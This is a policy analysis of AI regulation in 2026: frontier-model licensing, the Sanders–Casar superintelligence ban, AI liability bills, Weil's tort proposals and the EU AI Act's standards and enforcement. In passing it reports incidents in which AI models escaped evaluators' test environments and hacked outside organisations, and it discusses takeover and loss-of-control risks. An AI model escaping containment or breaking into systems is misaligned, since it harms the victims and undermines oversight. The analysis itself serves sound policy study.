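Amodei describes President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the order a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it.

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier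 Model Framework* (2026). The review window is 30 days. The order provides for a test and a threshold but gives the government no power to refuse a release, since it says that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The executive order provides for officials to see a model before release, while the accord leaves checks to companies and their auditors. A company that feared falling behind its competitors could abandon either arrangement without breaking the law. A House bill would at least make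 independent audits compulsory for large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

OpenAI's proposal, also from June, falls between voluntary review and licensing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines it provision by provision. OpenAI wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test every frontier model before release. But the Center could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if the Center missed its deadline. In a sudden takeoff, the Center would probably miss deadlines routinely, because new models would arrive faster than it could test them.

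### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want a much stricter system. They introduced their bill on 23 and 24 September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would start with a pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning such a system, or deploying one that was still unreleased.

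The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and approval for each model before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

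The bill would ban artificial superintelligence permanently, but descriptions of what it covers differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks or be easily modified to do so. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The early version would prohibit AI at the roughly human level where takeoff begins, while the later one would let takeoff begin and prohibit what comes next. Officials would then have to recognise when a system crossed that line. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out how hard that would be, since computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades.

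People who recklessly broke certain provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors compare this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies would risk a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business.

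These penalties would probably deter executives more than the Kill Switch Act's fines, because few people would risk prison to win a race. But a trial could easily take longer than a sudden takeoff, so the threat would work only on people who expected the courts to still have power afterwards.

Cappelletti (2026) says in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January, but Trump has resisted calls for much milder rules.

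### What each gate would catch

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on the first day of a six-month takeoff, gives it to its own researchers at once, and plans to release it five months later. A testing or licensing requirement that applied before internal use would stop the model on the first day, while one that applied at release would stop it only after it had done five months of research and perhaps helped build its successor.

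Requiring approval before training could cover even more of a takeoff, but examiners would have weaker evidence because there would be no finished model to test. They would have to rely on the developer's plans, its security and its previous model's test results.

| | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No requirement | No requirement | Voluntary review |
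| Anthropic's framework | No requirement | No approval, but risk reports cover the riskiest internal models | No approval, but an agency can block or reverse release |
| Sanders–Casar bill, during the pause | Prohibited | Unclear | Prohibited |
| Sanders–Casar bill, after the pause | Authorisation | Unclear | Approval |

Under Anthropic's proposal, risk reports would have to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones customers use. Officials would learn about these models, but perhaps too late. If a six-month takeoff began the day after a report came out, the next report would be due as the takeoff ended. The framework notes that more frequent reports may be necessary if progress accelerates. Advocates could ask for a fixed trigger, such as a report within 15 days whenever an internal model speeds up the developer's research by a set amount. Fifteen days is already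 the framework's limit for reporting a critical safety incident.

Legislators would also need to decide whether the agency's power to block "deployment" covers internal use. The framework mentions "internal deployment" elsewhere, so they could reasonably write the power to cover it.

The Sanders–Casar bill leaves a similar uncertainty about whether internal use counts as deployment. Suppose a company finished a powerful model the week before the pause began. It could not release the model or train it further, but if internal use is not deployment, its staff might still be able to use it for research. They could have it design better algorithms and test them on models below the threshold. As the algorithms improved, a permitted training run could match one that is over the threshold today. The secretary would adjust the threshold only once a year, which is too slow for a six-month takeoff.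 The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, but someone would have to establish that this model was one of them.

### Building the agency

The most practical objection to licensing is that no agency is ready to do it. Khan expects that it will take years to build the evaluation methods, definitions and qualified assessors that OpenAI's plan needs. She notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The same problem would affect two of Anthropic's four risk areas. Aviation also suggests that setting up an agency can be slow, since Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after the mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon that prompted it.

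Khan suggests that government examiners could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would have set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment and fined violators at least $1 million a day, according to its summary on Congress Docket. Using an existing department would save time on offices and security clearances, but the examiners would still have to invent some of the tests.

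Sanders and Casar deal with the delay by stopping development while the government builds the agency. The government could enforce their pause without examiners, as long as it could find large training runs and prosecute the people behind them. But the Senate could prolong the pause for years without voting to do so by refusing to confirm a secretary, and Congress could do the same by withholding the money for staff. An administration that disliked the pause could instead end it sooner by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. A fixed end date, which Congress could extend by a vote, would make both tactics harder.

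The ban on modifying models also needs an exception for safety work. Without one, a developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale could not retrain the model to correct it.

### Tests that miss the danger

Amodei supplies some of the best evidence against his own proposal. He says of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy far more easily than Congress can amend a law. Anthropic wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and expects the list of risks to change over time. Such updates could work well in a gradual takeoff, but in a sudden one examiners would probably have to use whatever tests they had at the start.

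Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. The Hugging Face breach began in an OpenAI evaluation. MeriTalk reports that Claude models also reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and got into three organisations' systems. Compulsory testing would mean more such tests, often by young organisations with less security than the developers. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect the models they handle, with stronger protection when their access is more dangerous. Any licensing law would need a similar rule from the day it takes effect.

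### Whether large companies would benefit

Critics of licensing often suspect large companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Khan calls the tests in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" that a startup would reach just as it tried to join the frontier. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most startups, but those that grew past the thresholds would face the same costs.

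Self-interest doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position. The company has asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passes a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). A company that only wanted lighter regulation would have asked for a single weak federal standard. Anthropic's framework also says that following the federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

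The Sanders–Casar pause might help incumbents more than Anthropic's tests would, even though the pause's sponsors are hostile to incumbents. Companies with large models already on the market could apparently keep selling them, while a newcomer could not train a competing model. The advantage would be small over six months, but a five-year pause could protect today's leaders from competition for that whole period.

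### Constitutional limits

American courts are wary of *prior restraints*, rules that stop speech before anyone can hear it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights. The law is unsettled. In a 1990s case about export licences for encryption software, a federal district court treated the software as speech, but the dispute never reached the Supreme Court.

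Even if releasing a model counted as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold licensing as long as developers have fair procedures for challenging a decision. They are less confident about a rule requiring AI research to be kept secret, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Licensing models is therefore easier to defend legally than restricting the publication of research, although a published algorithm could also speed up a takeoff.

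Fair procedures could weaken licensing in one respect. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to either approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it. If judges applied the same rule to AI models, an agency could no longer hold a model back just by delaying its decision.

Administrative law is a bigger obstacle. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency before the agency decides questions of great economic and political importance, so a president could not safely create a licensing system by executive order. Even after Congress acted, the agency would have to go through notice and comment and give reasons for each change. Mark and Scher fear that this process is too slow for AI, but Khan values it because it makes it harder for the best-informed companies to influence the rules in private.

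Congress could avoid some of the delay by writing the threshold and an initial set of tests into the law. The gate would then take effect sooner, but those tests would be difficult to change, which is the problem Amodei describes.

### Does licensing belong with the sudden-takeoff measures?

On the timing test, licensing does unusually well on response time, which is close to zero once a true licence requirement is in force, because the model is already on hold and nobody has to notice a warning sign. But it does badly on lead time, because it needs a law, a working agency and tests that examiners can trust.

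If Congress enacted both Anthropic's framework and the Sanders–Casar bill on 1 January 2028, a six-month takeoff might run from 1 March to 1 September. Developers would have until 1 July to start using independent evaluators, which would leave two months for the evaluators to report and the agency to act, possibly through a court. The Sanders–Casar pause could have stopped large training runs from January. If the takeoff began in mid-2027 instead, both laws would come too late. If it began in 2032, a licensing agency could have four years of experience and might be the best protection available.

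Licensing therefore helps in a sudden takeoff mainly if there is enough time to set it up first. The case for it is also strong in a gradual takeoff, when examiners could improve their tests with what they learned from each model they approved or refused. The pause, by contrast, could work almost immediately, but a long one would also delay useful systems, including some for medical research.

The permanent ban fits a gradual takeoff least well. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence after ten years, Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone could build it. A licensing agency could respond by changing its license conditions, which is closer to the OpenAI idea TechRadar describes, of raising limits as safety techniques improve.

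## Liability for AI harm: the 2026 bills in Congress

Unlike licensing, which lets officials decide whether a developer may release a model, liability leaves that decision to the developer but makes it pay for the harm that follows. Two proposals from October 2026, the AI Agent Accountability Act in the Senate and a draft House bill called the CLAIM Act, would make AI companies easier to sue. Both were prompted by that summer's break-ins by AI agents. They would rely mainly on courts, which is why people tend to class liability with the measures for a gradual takeoff.

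### How liability changes a developer's decision

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the usual argument that liability gives companies a financial reason to test for risks and build protections before release. A developer that thinks only about money will take a precaution if it costs less than the damages the developer can expect to avoid paying.

Suppose a developer could spend $10 million to isolate an agent better during testing, cutting the chance that it does $400 million of damage from 5% to 1%. This would reduce expected damages by 4% of $400 million, or $16 million, so the precaution is worth buying if victims always win in court. If they win only half the time, the developer's expected saving is $8 million, which is less than the precaution costs, and the developer is better off taking the risk.

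The incentive is much weaker when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Suppose a $200 million precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so society should want the developer to take it. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can't pay more than that, even if a court orders it to. The precaution therefore reduces the developer's expected payout by only 0.05% of $50 billion, or $25 million, which is an eighth of what the precaution costs.

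Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worse for smaller companies, since a startup with $1 billion would save only $500,000 by taking the same precaution. And after the worst disasters people fear from a takeoff, there might be no courts left to hear a claim.

### What victims can already do

Victims can already sue under existing law. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), lawsuits would most likely rest on negligence, meaning that a company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Victims of hacking may also have a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which lets people sue if they lose at least $5,000.

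Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that anti-hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes, however, that courts can treat a defendant who deliberately avoids learning the facts as if it knew them. Ballard Spahr (2026) points to the anti-hacking law's provision on reckless damage, which might apply to a company that disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks.

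Courts have not yet settled most questions about liability for AI harm. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law, and OpenAI is contesting the case.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would extend the federal anti-hacking law to two groups, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

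- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be liable, in both civil and criminal cases, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Victims would presumably sue under the anti-hacking law's existing civil provision. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue to stop a company that committed, attempted or conspired to commit a hacking offence.

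The standard for developers is close to negligence. A company that had reason to suspect its agent could hack couldn't excuse itself by saying it never tested for that ability. But a company with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under this rule, even if its agent broke out. The standard for operators is less clear, because an AI agent can't be reckless the way a person can. In an op-ed before the announcement, Hawley wrote that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", which suggests that the operator's own conduct is supposed to matter (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes the op-ed).

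The Senate bill is also narrower than some of Hawley's arguments for it. At a hearing on 30 September, he said that AI developers should face the same product liability as any other manufacturer (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). But the bill deals with hacking, so it would not cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon without breaking into a computer.

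Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties matter because, like a hospital attacked by someone else's AI agent, they never agreed to the developer's terms of service. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

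Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both proposals as creating claims over hacking incidents, although Trahan presented hers more broadly, as covering harms caused by AI agents. The CLAIM Act is a discussion draft, so she can still change its terms before introducing it. The standard of fault deserves the most attention. Under negligence, victims would have to show what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when only a few companies build such systems and those companies hold most of the evidence. Under strict liability, victims would need to prove only that the AI system caused the harm.

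Other drafts go further than the Hawley–Murphy bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 proposal would allow strict-liability claims as well as negligence claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable, and according to the institute's summary, no company could defend itself by arguing that the model "acted on its own". Joint liability also eases the asset limit, because someone harmed by a small developer's model might be able to collect from the much richer cloud company that distributed it.

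Product liability normally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, so it might not cover a model used only internally. Negligence and anti-hacking claims don't depend on a sale, so they are better suited to an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model.

Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the Hawley–Murphy bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would still need at least four Republicans. Hawley could be one of them, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes him as at odds with much of his party and the White House. President Trump could also veto any bill that passed.

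### Why liability suits a gradual takeoff

Liability becomes more effective as accidents and court cases accumulate. A developer can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen the first accident of a new kind, but that defence is much weaker by the tenth, as Minnesota Lawyer notes about hacking by AI agents. Other companies also learn from each judgment which precautions courts expect, and technical standards can help judges decide what counts as reasonable care. Insurers can use the record of claims to charge careless developers more.

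All of this takes time. In testimony to senators, the Institute for Law & AI warned that courts may be slow to respond because they can rule only on the cases before them. Federal civil cases that go to trial typically take about three years to get there, and appeals can add several more. Some well-known cases show the range:

| Case | Start | Later stage | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot's wrong advice on fares | Conversation in November 2022 | Tribunal orders compensation, February 2024 | 15 months |
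| Workday's AI hiring software | Lawsuit in February 2023 | Court lets the case proceed as a nationwide collective action, May 2025 | 27 months, with no final judgment |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill | Explosion in April 2010 | Court approves BP's settlement with governments, April 2016 | 6 years |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill | Spill in March 1989 | Supreme Court decides on punitive damages, June 2008 | 19 years |

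The Air Canada case was a small claim worth about 800 Canadian dollars, so it is a poor guide to a dispute over billions. The oil spills are closer in scale. Within two months of the explosion, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, but it was under heavy pressure from the White House and no court had yet ruled.

A three-year case is therefore like the slower rule in the timing test. That rule came too late in a six-month takeoff, but a ten-year takeoff left time for three rounds.

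### Weil's case for liability before a disaster

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that liability can have an effect long before a court rules on a catastrophe. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes changes to who pays, how much they pay and when.

Weil would start with strict liability for harm from advanced AI systems, much as American law already treats blasting with explosives. Under negligence law, liability depends mostly on whether the company neglected a known, reasonable precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably safe, a careful developer could release it and owe nothing when it caused harm. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, giving it a reason to do more safety research or delay the release. Weil thinks courts could adopt this rule without new legislation, so it could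 take effect sooner than a bill, but a court would need a suitable case first.

Even under strict liability, a developer can't pay more than its assets, so Weil would add punitive damages for near misses (smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic). The award would reflect the risk the developer took as well as the harm it caused.

In the example of the $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer can pay $50 billion, which leaves $950 billion that no court could collect. Without the precaution, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, so this uncollectable part represents $950 million of expected harm. If the same flaw has a 20% chance of causing a near miss, dividing $950 million by 20% gives a punitive award of $4.75 billion.

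If the precaution also halves the chance of a near miss, it saves the developer 10% of $4.75 billion, or $475 million. With the $25 million from the earlier calculation, the total saving is $500 million, which equals the expected harm that the precaution prevents, so the developer would now buy it.

This only works if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of a near miss were 2%, the award would have to be $47.5 billion, nearly everything the company owns, and if there were no near miss, there would be nothing to punish. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and Weil's award would be more than 47 times if the near miss did $100 million of damage.

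### Compulsory insurance

Weil's third proposal would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Insurance increases the money available to victims, and developers must pay premiums whether or not anyone sues.

The policy would have to cover $400 billion for the $200 million precaution to pay for itself through lower premiums, because 0.05% of $400 billion is $200 million. Experts at an October panel discussed using the Price-Anderson Act as a model (Keith 2026, *Panel*). That 1957 law requires nuclear operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability beyond that. Copying the limit for AI would bring back the problem that insurance is supposed to solve.

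Insurers may not want to cover AI harm either. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Insurers have little claims history to go on, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

If developers needed liability insurance before they could train or use a model, an insurer could block the model by refusing cover, much as a regulator could by refusing a licence. This requirement could therefore help in a sudden takeoff, as long as it covered internal use. But insurance policies usually run for a year, so a six-month takeoff could begin and end within one policy. Legislators could require developers to tell their insurers about any sharp acceleration, and let insurers change the terms when it happened.

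### If the developer expects takeoff to end first

Weil's other two proposals depend on the developer caring about a future judgment. Suppose the developer in the first example thinks there is a 75% chance that a takeoff will end before any court makes it pay, and that a judgment won't matter to it afterwards. It might expect to be too rich by then to notice the money, or powerful enough to ignore the court. The precaution costs $10 million but would save the developer only an expected $4 million (25% of $16 million), so the developer wouldn't buy it. To justify buying it, the developer would need to think there was at least a 62.5% chance that the judgment would matter.

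Strict liability makes victims more likely to win, and punitive damages increase what they receive, but this developer would discount both in the same way. A legislature could offset the discount by quadrupling the damages, but only until they equaled the company's assets. Developers also lose more by taking precautions in a race. A precaution that delays a model by a month matters little in a ten-year takeoff, but in a six-month takeoff the developer could lose its lead.

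But few developers can be that confident about when a takeoff will end. A developer that thought a sudden takeoff was only 20% likely would still have most of its usual reason to be careful. Lenders and investors may expect ordinary lawsuits even if the chief executive doesn't. Personal liability might also make executives more careful. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI's Sam Altman as well as the company, and Murphy says his bill would force executives to "develop responsibly or face prison time".

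A lawsuit can also have an effect before judgment. In the Florida case, the state has asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party had approved. Courts can grant emergency injunctions within days if the evidence is strong enough, so the most useful part of the Hawley–Murphy bill in a sudden takeoff could be the power it gives attorneys general to seek court orders. The attorneys general would still need evidence of a hacking offence, so the bill would not cover a developer whose models quietly accelerated its own research.

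### The withdrawn European directive

The European Union's experience suggests that even modest liability rules can be hard to pass. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have still required claimants to prove fault but made it easier to do so. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Industry groups had opposed the directive, and the Commission was by then trying to reduce regulation to make Europe more competitive.

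More than two years of work on a separate AI liability directive had produced no law, but the EU did adopt a new product liability directive in 2024. It covers software, including AI, and imposes strict liability for defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. Some governments and companies thought it made the separate directive unnecessary. The EU found it easier to update a law that companies already knew than to pass a new one for AI.

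American advocates face similar resistance. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that software has flourished partly because developers are hard to sue, and that wider liability could end its dynamism. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework that would protect developers from responsibility when third parties misuse their tools. But Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules alongside mandatory incident reporting.

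## Technical standards: the European Union's AI Act

In a negligence case, a court decides after the harm what a careful developer should have done. A technical standard specifies this in advance, in enough detail for engineers to follow. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on standards, and its timetable shows how long such a law can take to have any effect.

### How a standard gets legal force

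The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk systems*, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses credit, and for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots. The high-risk rules are broad, requiring, for instance, that people can oversee a system effectively. A technical standard can specify details that a company selling hiring software would otherwise have to work out itself, such as what a reviewer needs to see and when she should be able to overrule the system.

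According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, *harmonised standards* translate legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission, the EU's executive, requests them from recognised European standards bodies, checks them against the law, and lists those it approves in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat its system as lawful on the points the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Companies may ignore the standard, but then they have to show in some other way that they meet the law.

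A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, writes the AI standards. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat, describes members from more than 20 countries who represent businesses, researchers, consumers and campaign groups and have to agree on the text. Commission officials attend but do not draft the standards. Companies therefore help write the details of rules they must follow. A complainant to the European Ombudsman questioned the committee's transparency and the range of its experts.

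### From proposal to enforcement

The AI Act will take more than seven years to go from a proposal to full effect.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | None |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years, 3 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 4 years, 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years, 3 months |
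| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 6 years, 7 months |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices, begin | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 7 years, 3 months |

If a six-month takeoff had begun on 1 January 2026, developers of general-purpose models would already have had legal duties, but the Commission could not have enforced them until a month after the takeoff ended.

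Amending the Act was much quicker. The Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and the package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December, about a year after the proposal. A rule for frontier developers would meet more resistance than this ban, which few politicians wanted to oppose. Still, European advocates who expect a sudden takeoff would probably get a rule into force sooner by amending the Act than by asking for a new law.

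### How far late standards caused the postponement

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month the first high-risk duties were due to begin, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards. The committee's secretariat blamed the delay on the technical complexity of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

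CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026, more than three years after the request. The Commission's listing took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Another, on cybersecurity, was still a draft in mid-2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its planned publication date.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for those inside products. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and to national governments' delays in setting up authorities and arrangements for checking AI systems. The European Commission's original proposal also cited a lack of guidance and compliance tools.

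The design of that proposal is the best evidence that standards mattered a great deal. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the duties would have begun six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or substitutes were available. The latest possible start dates were December 2027 and August 2028. But the substitutes included guidelines that the Commission could write itself, so the duties never strictly depended on the committee.

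Late standards made the original dates hard to defend, but lawmakers could have let the duties begin without standards, at a higher cost to companies. Even if the committee had finished on time, the gaps in national enforcement would still have given lawmakers a reason to wait. The final law uses fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if some standards are missing.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

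General-purpose models are the most likely to drive a takeoff, but the committee is currently working on standards for high-risk systems. *Article 40* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models. For now, developers of these models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others contributed. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, two months after the deadline in the AI Act.

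The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with *systemic risk*, those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The AI Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in Anthropic's framework. Developers of these models promise to write a safety framework and to test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Before they proceed, they must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also protect the model's weights from theft and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In most cases they must use outside evaluators, and they must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

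Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

The Code was quicker to write partly because a small group could settle the wording, while the standards committee needs broad agreement. The Code also leaves many details to each developer and has less legal force. Signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity.

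### Do standards suit only a gradual takeoff?

The Code slightly weakens the claim that standards suit only a gradual takeoff. If experts started at the first sign of a one-year takeoff and worked as fast as they did on the Code, they would finish with less than three months left. In a six-month takeoff, they would finish too late. The experts who wrote the Code could start in 2024 only because the AI Act was already law, and the Code appeared more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act.

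A standard already in use does better on the timing test. If a developer has secured its weights and learned to monitor its agents before takeoff, those protections work on the first day, and no official has to notice a warning sign. This is a good reason to finish standards early, even for someone who expects a sudden takeoff. But experts would have chosen those protections for earlier, weaker systems and would have no time to revise them.

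### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

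The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised this possibility for "extreme cases" and told developers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

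So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about training data and copyright. The AI Office has also set up a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The tool could matter if only a developer's own staff can see that a takeoff is happening.

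On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the number of incidents and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In November she still described an investigation as a possible next step, although some news reports in October had called the Commission's inquiries an investigation. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these powers.

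The more specific questions came 108 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 12 of those days, and it might move faster in an obvious emergency. But 108 days is more than half of a six-month takeoff, and officials were still collecting basic facts at the end of that time.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, with some arguing that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official gave a broader reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened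 with Hugging Face.

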